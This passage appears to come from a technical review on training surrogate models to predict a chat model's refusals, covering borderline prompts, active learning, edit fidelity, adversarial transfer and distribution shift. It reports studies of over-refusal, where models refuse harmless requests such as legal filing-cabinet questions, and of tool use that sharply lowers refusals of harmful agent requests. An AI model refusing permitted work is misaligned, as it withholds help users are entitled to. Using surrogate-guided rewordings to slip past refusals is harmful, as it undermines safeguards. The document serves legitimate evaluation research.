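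This method needs far fewer test runs than collecting refusals from many models. However, it ranks prompts by how well they match a typical over-refusal, not by how close the refusal probability is to one half, so a prompt that the target always refuses could rank at the top. The set also reflects the boundaries of the models used to build it, and an outside auditor can't repeat the procedure on a closed target.

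Disagreement between models is another possible guide to which prompts are borderline. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, and found that twelve models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them. Differences between two Claude models exposed many unnecessary refusals. Prompts that divide models are a demanding test for a surrogate, because it can't predict one particular model just from what chat models usually do. But disagreement between models doesn't show that any of them is inconsistent, since each may always make the same decision on a given prompt.

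Some prompt sets define "borderline" by rule. Weidener and colleagues used the same protein-design task throughout and changed only the target protein. Their borderline tier contains proteins from organisms in a middle category of official risk lists. This is a good way to test whether a surrogate responds to the organism as the large model does, but the rule was not based on any model's refusals.

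All of these sets can supply candidate prompts. The evaluator still has to run the target model several times on each prompt, preferably in several wordings, to learn which prompts are borderline for that model and which ones it answers or refuses depending on the wording.

### Choosing which prompts to label

Borderline prompts can also be valuable for training. Suppose every prompt had a position on a single scale from 0 to 1, and the target refused everything above some unknown point. Labeling ten prompts at random positions would typically locate that point within an interval of about 0.18. Labeling ten prompts chosen one at a time, each at the midpoint of the remaining interval, would narrow it to about 0.001. Real prompts differ in many more ways, so the actual gain is smaller, but labels far from the boundary still tend to confirm what the surrogate already predicts.

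Active learning applies this idea by using the partly trained surrogate to choose which prompts to label next. The most common method, according to *LLM on a Budget* (2025), is uncertainty sampling, which ranks each item by 1 minus the probability of its most likely label and sends the highest-ranked items for labelling. With two labels, these are the prompts with a predicted refusal probability closest to one half.

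Querying the target on prompts where the surrogate predicts a refusal probability near 0.5 can waste queries. The surrogate may predict 0.5 because it has not yet learned how the target responds to a prompt, or because the target refuses that prompt half the time. In the second case, another label is equally likely to be a refusal or not, so it helps little in locating the boundary.

A method called BALD can help separate these cases. As *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) describes it, the classifier makes several predictions for each item with random parts of the network switched off, and BALD selects the items whose predictions differ most. If the predictions for a prompt are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the surrogate still has something to learn, whereas if they are all close to 0.5, it may already have learned that the target sometimes refuses the prompt and sometimes answers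 it.

Both methods depend on the surrogate's current probabilities, which a biased starting set can distort. Suppose an auditor begins with requests about violence, and the surrogate predicts with high confidence that the target will answer every question about copyright. Neither method will select many copyright questions, so the auditor may never discover that the surrogate is wrong. Including some random prompts in every batch reduces this risk.

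*Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) copies text and image classifiers by selecting uncertain queries, then picking a varied subset of them, then keeping those where the copy and the target seem to differ most. It needed only the target's predicted labels and used about 1,000 to 8,500 queries. The copies' predictions were two to four times closer to the target's than those of copies made with other active-learning methods. A chat model's labels are noisier than a classifier's, so the advantage may be smaller for refusals.

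A surrogate trained mainly on prompts near the boundary can become less accurate on ordinary prompts, especially if it is small. The auditor therefore needs a random sample of ordinary traffic to test the surrogate and set the threshold.

### Letting the surrogate abstain

A surrogate can avoid many errors by predicting only when it is confident. If its probability is always within η of the target's, and it abstains whenever its own probability is within η of one half, then every prediction it makes matches the target's majority decision. A disagreement would require the two probabilities to lie on opposite sides of one half, which would put the surrogate's probability within η of one half, where it abstains.

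Predicting single runs requires a stricter rule. When η is 0.05, the surrogate's refusal probability must be at least 0.95 to guarantee that the target refuses in at least 90% of runs.

Gondil's study shows how much the benefit depends on the predictor. The next table compares predictions made at the highest confidence (5 out of 5) with all others. The last column is calculated from the reported figures.

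| Model | Share of predictions at top confidence | Correct at top confidence | Correct on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.2% | 96.4% | About 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% | 98.3% | About 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.0% | 89.8% | About 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.1% | 76.3% | About 94% |

For Sonnet 4.5, abstaining on 15% of requests removes about two-thirds of the errors. GPT-5.2's confidence is much less useful, since 80% of its errors occur at the highest confidence level. Llama is more accurate when it is less confident, so keeping only its most confident predictions makes the results worse.

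Gondil recommends recalibrating overconfident models before relying on their confidence. Recalibration would correct GPT-5.2's top rating to its true value of about 90%, but it would not identify which of those predictions are wrong, because they all have the same rating. A surrogate that outputs a finer range of probabilities may do better, but its builder should check that its errors become rarer as its confidence rises, both overall and separately near the boundary, since many easy prompts can hide overconfidence on the hard ones.

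Abstaining also requires something better to defer to. *SafeRoute* (2025) describes a content-safety system in which a small classifier handles easy prompts and a larger one handles hard ones. A separate model learns to recognise prompts that the small classifier gets wrong and the large one gets right. This is a more useful test than uncertainty alone, because some prompts are hard for both classifiers.

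*CT0* (2026) tested how well a fast classifier could recognise refusals in 600 completed replies. The classifier alone was right on 96.5% of them, but when it passed uncertain cases to the chat model that had written the replies, accuracy fell to 82.3%. Used alone, the chat model missed almost half of its own refusals.

When a surrogate abstains, the evaluator can fall back on running the prompt through the target model. One run is usually enough to tell whether the target refuses a wording-sensitive prompt. The target's response to a borderline prompt can change from run to run, so the evaluator needs repeated runs to estimate how often it refuses.

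## Whether surrogate and target react alike when a prompt is edited

A surrogate can agree with the target on every test prompt and still rely on parts of the prompt that make no difference to the target. Suppose every test prompt with the word "kill" asks about killing a person, and the target refuses them all. A surrogate that predicts a refusal whenever a prompt contains "kill" agrees with the target on all of these prompts, and so does a surrogate that has learned that the target refuses to help hurt people.

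The two surrogates make different predictions for the harmless question "How do I kill a Python process?" If the target answers it, only the word-based surrogate is wrong. Changing "kill" to "stop" shows that the verb caused the error, because the word-based surrogate now predicts an answer, while the target answers both versions. Ordinary test prompts rarely show which feature caused an error, because violent verbs, human victims and hostile phrasing tend to occur together, whereas an edit changes only one of them.

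Edits can also reveal differences between the models when neither model's decision changes. These differences can be measured in the log-odds of refusal, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the refusal probability. Suppose the target refuses the "kill" version 5% of the time and the "stop" version 1% of the time, while the surrogate predicts 40% and 1%. Both models are more likely to answer than refuse either version, so their labels agree. But changing "kill" to "stop" lowers the target's log-odds by 1.7 and the surrogate's by 4.2, so the surrogate is far more sensitive to the word.

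This difference matters a great deal to an auditor who tries thousands of rewordings on the surrogate to learn which words lead the target to refuse. It may not matter to someone who uses a surrogate only to filter prompts.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

Chlenski and colleagues at Meta measured how similarly language models respond to deletions from a prompt. They tested the models on question answering and related kinds of classification, not refusal, and compared ready-made models instead of training one to copy another.

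Their main benchmark was BoolQ, a collection of true-or-false questions about short passages, from which they used the 3,270 validation examples. They scored each model's answer by its log-odds,

ℓ(x) = log P(true) − log P(false).

This also works for some closed models. A model turns its raw score for each token into a log-probability by subtracting a constant that depends on the scores of all tokens. Outsiders can't calculate the constant, but it is the same for "true" and "false", so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other.

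The researchers then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change in log-odds. If a model's log-odds fall from 2.3 to 0.3 when a sentence is missing, that sentence contributed 2.0 towards "true". For each pair of models, they calculated two scores:

- **Prediction fidelity:** the squared correlation (r²) between the two models' log-odds across prompts.
- **Attribution fidelity:** the squared correlation between the effects of the same deletions on the two models.

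An r² of 1 means that a straight line predicts one model's values perfectly from the other's, and an r² of 0 means that the line doesn't help predict them at all.

The eleven models came from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families and formed 55 pairs. The median r² was 0.72 for predictions and 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences, and predictions agreed better than deletion effects in every pair. When the researchers deleted single words instead, the median for deletion effects fell to 0.17.

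Random variation between runs explains almost none of the shortfall. The researchers ran every model five times and calculated that this variation alone would allow an r² of at least 0.91 for any pair. To measure how much two models could agree without responding to the content of sentences, they shuffled one model's effects among sentences with the same role and position in prompts where the models had given the same answers. An r² of 0.175 remained, mainly because deleting the question itself moves any model away from its answer. For sentences in the passage, r² was 0.40 before shuffling and only 0.017 after, so the models did respond to some of the same content.

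Some simple algebra shows how predictions can agree better than the effects of edits. If the surrogate's score is the target's score plus an error, s(x) = t(x) + e(x), then the effect of changing x to x′ is

s(x) − s(x′) = [t(x) − t(x′)] + [e(x) − e(x′)].

Suppose the target's scores have a variance of 100 across prompts, and the surrogate's scores equal the target's plus independent errors with a variance of 10. The r² between the two sets of scores is 100/110 = 0.91. If the true effects of the edits have a variance of 10, the r² between the surrogate's effects and the target's is only 10/(10 + 20) = 0.33, because each effect is the difference between two scores and so contains two errors. But if the surrogate's error is the same before and after each edit, the errors cancel and the r² is 1. How well the surrogate predicts the effects of edits therefore depends on whether its errors change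 with the wording.

Two models can have an r² of 1 and still change their decisions on different edits. The measure doesn't depend on scale, so a surrogate whose log-odds always move half as far as the target's gets a perfect score. An evaluator should also count how often an edit changes each model's decision.

### Holding the correct answer fixed

The gap between 0.72 and 0.45 makes the models' reasons look more different than they are. Most models give high log-odds when the correct answer is "true" and low log-odds when it is "false". The log-odds of two competent models therefore correlate strongly across all prompts, even if the models' confidence varies quite differently among the "true" questions. This doesn't raise the correlation between deletion effects in the same way, because each effect compares two versions of the same question.

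Chlenski and colleagues recalculated both scores within groups of prompts that share a correct answer.

| Prompts | Median r² for predictions | Median r² for deletions | Pairs in which predictions agree better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 | 52 of 55 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 | 19 of 55 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.21 | 0.56 | 3 of 55 |
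| "False", and both models are right | 0.20 | 0.51 | 2 of 55 |

When the correct answer is held fixed, the gap narrows or disappears, and among questions that both models get right it reverses. The last two rows exaggerate the reversal somewhat, because keeping only correct answers removes all log-odds on one side of zero, and a narrower range of values usually lowers a correlation.

The same effect could make a surrogate for refusals look more faithful than it is. If a test set mixes plainly harmful requests with everyday ones, the refusal probabilities of any surrogate that tells them apart will correlate well with the target's. An evaluator should therefore also calculate the correlation separately for harmful and harmless prompts.

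The overall prediction score is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Ranking the 55 pairs by this score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by attribution fidelity (rank correlation 0.94), so an auditor with several candidates could start with the one whose predictions agree best. Choosing a surrogate from the target's own model family made little difference, as the median for deletions was 0.49 within families and 0.44 between them.

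The surrogate's attention weights, which determine how much each token influences the processing of others, would have been a misleading guide to how the target reacts to an edit. The five open models distributed their attention very similarly (r² = 0.90), but one model's attention to a sentence barely predicted whether deleting it would push another model towards "true" or "false" (r² = 0.002).

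Surrogate and target agreed even less on the effects of changing the system prompt than on the effects of deletions. In a test with 400 harder problems, the researchers replaced the system prompt with ten alternatives. The two GPT models' log-odds agreed closely under any one system prompt, with an average r² of 0.84, but the shifts caused by changing it had an r² of only about 0.10. A surrogate that matches a target under one operator's instructions may therefore poorly predict the effect of new ones.

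### When a surrogate finds the sentence that matters

The averages hide large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues measured how often Qwen 2.5 14B, an open model, identified the sentence in a passage that most influenced GPT-4o. They ranked the prompts by how strongly Qwen's own answer depended on a single sentence. In the top third, Qwen picked GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest. In that top third, picking a sentence at random would have succeeded 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have succeeded 63% of the time.

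Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify these prompts. A model can be confident without depending on any one sentence. An auditor deciding when to trust a surrogate's explanation should therefore check how much the surrogate's prediction changes when one passage is removed, rather than how close it is to 0 or 1.

The method worked much better for "true" answers than for "false" ones. A passage often states a true claim in one sentence, whereas a claim may be false because nothing in the passage supports it. Refusals may show a similar asymmetry. A single phrase can cause a refusal, so deleting it has a clear effect. But a model may answer a prompt because nothing in it is objectionable, and no deletion can reveal that.

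The surrogate was also worse at explaining mistakes it didn't share. When a target and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, both answers depended on the same sentence in 66% to 80% of top-third cases, depending on the target. When Qwen answered correctly, the figure was 40% to 49%. If this holds for refusals, a surrogate that correctly treats a request as harmless will be of little use for explaining why the target refused it.

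### Harmless wording that sets off refusals

Safety training can teach a model to refuse harmless wording just because it appeared in harmful training requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call such wording a refusal trigger. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests as harmless ones, and kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o was also willing to answer it. For example, GPT-4o rewrote a request for how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents as a request to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally. It then produced three further versions, each less similar to the original, ending with a request for how to obtain documents safely in an office.

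The table shows the percentage of harmless rewrites that each of two Llama models refused before and after fine-tuning. The training data mixed harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with answers. The Llama 3 model was an "uncensored" version that had lost most of its refusals.

| Harmless version | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
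| Closest to the harmful request | 3.6 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 66.9 |
| Reworded | 3.2 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 66.1 |
| Some details removed | 3.2 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 62.3 |
| Only the general aim left | 2.0 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 31.7 |

Rewording alone hardly changed the refusal rates, which suggests the models linked refusal to the situation described and not just to particular words. The rates fell most when the filing cabinet and similar details were removed. However, the last version is also vaguer, which could make a refusal less likely. The researchers created these models for the experiment, so the percentages don't show how often commercial models behave this way.

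A surrogate may not share a target's triggers, because they come from the target's safety training, which the surrogate's builder usually can't see. The surrogate can learn them from the target's decisions, but only if its training prompts include harmless requests about filing cabinets and the like. If neither the training set nor the test set includes such requests, the surrogate can miss the triggers and still score well.

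Xue and colleagues also found that closely matched harmless examples can be more useful than many ordinary ones. When they trained the Llama 3 model with about 22,000 everyday instructions as its harmless examples, it refused 99% of a set of database questions. It refused only 5% when they instead used 248 harmless examples based on the triggers, though it also became slightly less reliable at refusing harmful requests. Someone building a surrogate could try something similar by collecting the target's decisions on pairs of prompts that differ only in the harmful part.

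### Running the deletion test on refusals

Because triggers exist, the deletion test is worth repeating with refusals. An evaluator would take prompts that the target refuses, edit one phrase at a time, and compare the change in the target's refusal probability with the change in the surrogate's prediction.

Replacing a phrase is usually better than deleting it. Deletion can leave a prompt that nobody would write. Deleting the request also makes almost any model stop refusing, which would inflate agreement between surrogate and target, as deleting the question did on BoolQ. Replacing "kill" with "stop" in a question about software keeps the request intact.

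For a target that doesn't reveal log-probabilities, the evaluator has to estimate each edit's effect from repeated runs. If the target refuses both versions of a prompt about half the time, the estimated difference has a standard error of √(2 × 0.25/n), or 16 percentage points with 20 runs of each version. Testing five edits of each of 200 prompts, plus the originals, would take 24,000 runs at 20 runs per version. The evaluator should also measure effects as differences in probability instead of log-odds, because estimated log-odds are infinite when every run ends the same way.

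Noise in these estimates limits the score of even a perfect surrogate. If the effects estimated from two independent sets of runs correlate at 0.6, the r² between a surrogate's predictions and one set of effects can't exceed about 0.6. A measured r² of 0.5 would then be close to the best possible result.

The closed models in the BoolQ test returned log-probabilities for only the 19 most likely tokens, so "true" or "false" was sometimes missing when a model gave the other answer a very high probability. Chlenski and colleagues left those cases out, so their results are less informative about highly confident answers. Missing log-probabilities would be a bigger problem for refusals, because a target refuses or answers most prompts with near certainty.

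### How far apart two boundaries lie

Research on image classifiers offers another way to compare models, which is to measure how much an input must change before each model's decision changes. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, started from an image x and moved in a fixed direction d until a classifier f changed its decision. The distance moved, D(f, x), is the distance to the classifier's boundary in that direction. The distance between the boundaries of two classifiers is then

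|D(f₁, x) − D(f₂, x)|.

They used three directions: towards the nearest test image of another class, towards an image altered to fool the first classifier, and towards a random image that the classifier put in another class. They compared three quite different types of classifier on handwritten digits and on Android malware. In most cases, two classifiers' boundaries were closer to each other than to the input. From a typical digit, for example, the boundary of the simplest classifier was about 4 units away in the direction of another class, and the other classifiers' boundaries were within 1 unit of that boundary.

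Altered inputs transfer between models when the models' boundaries are close together, because a change that carries an image well past one boundary will usually carry it past the other too. This also makes transfer a coarse test of how closely the boundaries match. When Tramèr and colleagues trained one network to resist altered images, the average distance between its boundary and an ordinary network's rose from 0.32 to 0.63. The ordinary network's boundary was 1.64 units from the original images, so a change of about 2.3 units was typically enough to cross both. The alterations measured 5 units, so they could still transfer easily even though the gap had nearly doubled.

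Prompts have no natural unit of distance, but an evaluator could count steps along a series of versions like the four in the filing-cabinet example. If the target stops refusing at the second version and the surrogate predicts refusals until the fourth, their boundaries are two steps apart on that series. This is more informative than a single yes-or-no comparison, though the steps may differ in size.

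### Students that agree until the input changes

Training a student model to imitate a teacher model doesn't ensure that they agree on altered inputs. In *Faithful Knowledge Distillation*, Lamb, Brunel and colleagues (2023) counted the test images on which student and teacher agreed, then searched for small changes that made them disagree. They call a student an (ε, δ)-faithful imitator around an image if its confidences differ from the teacher's by at most δ for every change of size up to ε.

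The table shows the percentage of images on which the two models agreed and the search found no disagreement. The size of a change is the most that any pixel's value could change, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Images | Largest change | Ordinary student | Student trained on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.025 | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.2 | 68.7% | 91.1% |
| Small colour photos (CIFAR-10) | 0.016 | 60% | 80% |
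| Small colour photos (CIFAR-10) | 0.078 | 13% | 43% |

The students in the last column learned through what Lamb and colleagues call faithful distillation. Each training step searches for the small input change on which student and teacher differ most, then trains the student to match the teacher there. This reduced disagreement a lot, but on photos, student and teacher still disagreed in more than half of cases under the larger changes.

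These percentages may be too high, because a search can miss a disagreement. Lamb and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much the two models' confidences could differ under any change of a given size. For the faithful student on photos, this limit averaged 0.47 at the smallest change and 0.99 at three times that size. Confidences cannot differ by more than 1, so the second limit guarantees almost nothing.

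The test is also much stricter than ordinary agreement, because a single disagreement among all the possible changes counts as a failure. The same would be true of prompts. If a surrogate matches the target on 95% of prompts and its errors are independent, it will match on a prompt and all five of its edited versions only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). An evaluator who reports a figure like this should also report the number of edits and, preferably, the agreement on individual edits.

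### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much of a small change's effect on one classifier carries over to another. The gradient of a classifier's loss lists how quickly the loss rises as each part of the input increases. If g is the target's gradient and ĝ the surrogate's, a small change v raises the target's loss by about v·g. The change of length ε that raises the surrogate's loss most points along its own gradient, so v = εĝ/‖ĝ‖. Its effect on the target is therefore

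ε (ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε‖g‖R, where R = (ĝ·g)/(‖ĝ‖‖g‖).

R is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and target's gradients. A change of size ε can affect the target by at most ε‖g‖, where g is the target's gradient, and R is the share of that maximum achieved by the change that most affects the surrogate. For example, gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) give an R of 24/25 = 0.96. With (3, 4) and (4, −3), R is 0, so the change that most affects the surrogate has no effect on the target.

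In tests on digits and malware, when two classifiers had higher gradient alignment, the best changes for attacking each were more similar, and changes made for one were more effective against the other. Alignment is therefore a fairly direct measure of whether two models are sensitive to the same features. But calculating it requires both models' gradients, and an outside auditor doesn't have the chat model's. As a rough substitute, the auditor can compare how individual edits change each model's refusal probability.

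In the formula, the effect depends on the target's own sensitivity, ‖g‖, as well as on R, so transfer does not measure similarity alone. Demontis and colleagues found that changes made for almost any other classifier could cause random forests to misclassify digits. One decision tree separated eights from nines by checking whether a single pixel was brighter than 0.002, so nearly any alteration could change its decision.

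Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* that a surrogate's altered images can transfer more often when its loss becomes smoother, even if its gradients become less similar to the target's. Ranking surrogates by how often their altered images transfer could therefore favour a smooth model over a more faithful one.

### What a transfer rate measures

One objection to treating transfer as a sign of similar boundaries is that transfer can depend on the direction, while similarity should be the same both ways. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, cite earlier work in which the transfer rate changed when two models swapped roles. They reply that transfer depends only on where the two boundaries lie around each particular input, not on how similar they are overall.

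Changes to an input can transfer from the target to the surrogate but not the other way, even though the distance between their boundaries is the same in both directions. Suppose an input is at 0, the surrogate's boundary is at 1 and the target's is at 1.5. A change of 1.1, made to cross the surrogate's boundary, doesn't reach the target's. A change of 1.6, made to cross the target's boundary, crosses both.

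Katzir and Elovici also showed that individual cases can be unpredictable. They trained 102 networks on the same photos, with the same design but different random starting weights, and used two as surrogates and the other 100 as targets. For each surrogate, they made 10,000 altered images that lay just past its boundary, using the same settings for both sets. Whether an alteration transferred was the same for both surrogates in about 80% of cases, but mostly because many alterations fooled no target. Without those, the figure was 27%, or 14% when the target also had to make the same wrong choice as the surrogate. Alterations this close to the boundary are a severe test, but small differences between models also matter most there.

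In another of their experiments, alterations of handwritten digits transferred to random forests 74% of the time, but to networks with the surrogate's design and training data only 8% of the time. A higher transfer rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is more similar to the surrogate.

Refusal transfer is easier to interpret if the evaluator makes the same edits for both models. For example, the evaluator could edit 1,000 prompts on which the surrogate and target agree, then record whether each model's decision changes.

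| | Target's decision changes | Target's decision stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's decision changes | 45 | 5 |
| Surrogate's decision stays the same | 155 | 795 |

Of the 50 edits that change the surrogate's prediction, 45 also change the target's decision, so the transfer rate from surrogate to target, which is the surrogate's precision, is 90%. The target's decision changes on 200 edits in total, so the transfer rate from target to surrogate, which is the surrogate's recall, is only 22.5%. The surrogate misses more than three-quarters of the edits that change the target's decision, and an auditor who looked only at precision would overrate it. The two models agree on 84% of the edited prompts, only four points more than if the surrogate had never changed its prediction.

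Jagielski and colleagues found that more faithful copies produce more transferable inputs, but a high transfer rate doesn't necessarily mean that a copy is faithful. It can also come from a sensitive target, a smooth surrogate or large edits. A low rate doesn't prove that two models disagree on ordinary inputs either. Tramèr and colleagues built a set of altered digits on which two types of classifier could both do well, even though inputs that fooled one didn't transfer to the other.

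Inputs that mislead a partial copy of a language model often mislead the full model. This is weak evidence about a surrogate built without access to the target's internals, because a partial copy contains some of the target's layers. Stronger evidence would be that small edits that change either model's decision to refuse usually change the other's too, when the evaluator chose the edits without consulting either model. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of prompt and edit tested.

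## What happens on new kinds of prompts and after the target changes

A surrogate's agreement score applies only to the target and prompts it was measured on, and either can change once the surrogate is in use. Users may send the same kinds of prompt in different proportions, such as more borderline requests and fewer harmless ones, or send kinds that the test set lacked, such as requests in another language. The target may also change, because its developer releases a new version or an operator gives it new instructions, tools or a persona. An evaluator can calculate the effect of new proportions from the old test results. New kinds of prompt and a changed target are harder to deal with because the old results contain little information about them.

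### A different mix of familiar prompts

Overall agreement is the average of the agreement within each group of prompts, weighted by how common the group is. An evaluator who has measured each group separately can therefore calculate overall agreement for a new mix of prompts by changing the weights.

| Group | Agreement within the group | Share of test prompts | Share of prompts in use |
|---|---|---|---|
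| Clearly harmless | 98% | 80% | 40% |
| Clearly harmful | 95% | 15% | 20% |
| Borderline | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| Overall agreement | | 95.9% | 84.2% |

The surrogate predicts each group exactly as well as before. Overall agreement falls by 11.7 points only because borderline prompts are eight times as common. Most errors on those prompts come from chance and small changes in wording.

The new figure is also less certain. If the test set contained 100 borderline prompts, the 65% has a margin of error of about 9 points. That adds less than half a point of uncertainty to the overall score when borderline prompts make up 5% of the mix, but almost four points when they make up 40%.

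The calculation assumes that agreement within each group stays the same, which may not hold if the groups are too broad. For example, Weidener and colleagues found that Anthropic's models refused 10% of requests to predict the structure of harmless human proteins, but refused every request to make such proteins more stable. An evaluator who put all harmless protein research into one group could miss the effect of users moving from one task to the other.

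### A limit on how far agreement can fall

A mathematical bound covers any change in the prompts, including a change to new kinds, as long as the target stays the same. Let P(x) be the probability of prompt x in the test and Q(x) its probability in use. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

summed over all possible prompts. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no prompts in common. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of prompts. The prompts on which surrogate and target agree form such a set, and its probability is the agreement rate, so

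|agreement in use − agreement in the test| ≤ TV(P, Q).

For the two mixes in the table, the distance is ½(0.40 + 0.05 + 0.35) = 0.40, so the bound guarantees only that agreement stays above 55.9%. Agreement actually falls to 84.2%. The bound is loose because it covers the worst case, in which the surrogate was always right on the prompts that became rarer and is always wrong on those that became more common.

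The bound is weakest when the new prompts differ most from the test prompts, which is when an evaluator most needs it. If the test prompts were all in English and the new ones are all in Finnish, the distance between them is 1 and the bound allows any level of agreement.

Estimating the distance is also difficult. Long prompts rarely repeat, so even two samples from the same source may have no prompts in common. An evaluator can train a classifier to tell test prompts from new ones, but this gives only a lower limit. If the classifier correctly labels a fraction c of an equal mixture of the two, the distance is at least 2c − 1. Accuracy of 90% therefore means a distance of at least 0.8, which makes the bound useless. If the classifier fails, the distance could still be large, because a better classifier might succeed.

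### Predictions on unfamiliar datasets

Most of the evidence about new kinds of prompt comes from related tasks. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to predict from a question's text whether a particular language model would answer it correctly. Of the related tasks, this is the closest to predicting refusals. It measures something close to fidelity because the classifier has to predict one model's behaviour, although it predicts correct answers rather than refusals.

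The researchers trained the classifiers on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, and tested them on other MMLU-Pro questions and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They measured what share of questions a user could let the model answer while keeping its error rate below 20%, 10% or 5%. This share was lower on BIG-Bench Hard. The best pairs of model and classifier on BIG-Bench Hard also differed from the best pairs on MMLU-Pro. A builder who picks a surrogate by its score on familiar prompts may therefore not get the best one for new prompts.

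The result is weak evidence about how much skill a good surrogate would lose, because most of the 492 pairs were close to chance even on familiar questions and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. The share of usable questions also falls when the language model answers the new questions less accurately, even if the classifier predicts its errors just as well.

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested predictors of when guardrails, classifiers that flag harmful or manipulative inputs, make mistakes. The three guardrails were open but treated as closed, so each predictor saw only the input and the guardrail's decision. The researchers trained the predictors on 12 safety and security datasets and tested them on a 13th, repeating this until each dataset had been the test set once. The table shows how often three of the predictors were right about whether the guardrail had made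 a mistake. A predictor that always judged the guardrail correct would score the same as the guardrail's own accuracy.

| Guardrail | Guardrail's own accuracy | GPT-5.4 with ten examples | Small classifier | Fine-tuned Phi-4 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84.0% | 72.6% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 76.1% | 70.6% | 76.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 81.5% | 70.3% | 76.2% |

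These figures measure accuracy, not fidelity. Because there are only two labels, anyone who knows the guardrail's decision and whether it is wrong also knows the correct label. GPT-5.4 could therefore have scored 84% just by judging the inputs better than a guardrail with 2 billion parameters, without learning anything about how that guardrail behaves. The averages also don't show failures on particular datasets. For Qwen3Guard, GPT-5.4 did no better on 7 of the 13 datasets than the rule of always trusting the guardrail.

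The predictors' rankings held up better than their probabilities. Even the best-calibrated predictor had an average calibration error of about 20 points on unseen datasets. But the decisions that the best predictors rated most likely to be correct, 24% to 36% of the total depending on the guardrail, had an error rate of at most 10%. A surrogate's owner might likewise use its scores to decide which new prompts to check first, but shouldn't assume that the target will refuse 90% of the prompts with a predicted refusal probability of 0.9.

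A much sharper failure occurred in a 2026 competition run by PAN, which organises text-analysis contests. One task was to decide whether an AI model's written reasoning was safe. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports that a classifier based on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, scored 0.834 on validation data but 0.448 on the test. The score averages the F1 scores for the two labels, so it measures how well the classifier predicted them. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the labels were equally common.

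The training texts were in one language and usually had 40 to 56 reasoning steps, while the test texts averaged five steps and covered more than 15 languages. A simpler classifier based on word counts did worse in validation (0.793) but better on the test (0.500). Condrey suggests that validation on familiar data favours classifiers that rely on cues peculiar to that data. In another of the competition's tasks, one such cue, a "Final Answer" heading, appeared in 93.6% of the training data and none of the test data. Someone building a surrogate can check, without any new labels, whether the words that most affect its predictions still occur in the new prompts.

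Condrey raised the test score to 0.640 by splitting the task in two, using a large model to judge whether the user's request was harmful and a list of phrases in 22 languages to detect a refusal in the reasoning. Judging harm separately would help a surrogate less, because the target might refuse the same harmful request in English and answer it in another language.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found an even larger fall in accuracy for Qwen3Guard-8B. The model was right on 91.0% of test prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones, for an overall accuracy of 85.3%.

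The rules can also change while the prompts stay similar. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) tested content-safety classifiers on standard benchmarks and then under custom policies, such as a ban on tax advice. WildGuard's average F1 against the correct labels, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.832 to 0.688. A Llama model fine-tuned on WildGuard's training data also scored 0.832 on the standard benchmarks but 0.845 under the custom policies, so the standard scores did not show which classifier would handle new rules better.

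### Tools, personas and instructions

Giving a chat model tools can change its refusals, even for the same request. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, sent eight open models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark for models that act through software tools. They tested the models under three conditions: with chat only, with the relevant tools visible but instructions to reply in words, and with instructions to use the tools.

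The table shows refusal rates for four of the models, and the last column is calculated from those rates. A surrogate that predicted every chat decision correctly would disagree with the tool-using model on a share of requests at least as large as the difference between the two refusal rates.

| Model | Chat only | Tools visible | Told to use tools | Highest possible agreement for a perfect chat surrogate |
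|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% | 72% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 85% |

Refusals fell in all eight models, by 15.5 to 84.4 points when the models had instructions to use the tools. A system prompt that encouraged tool use but offered no tools had little effect. The comparison is inexact because a judge model labelled the chat replies, while the researchers counted calls to the relevant functions as compliance in the tool setting.

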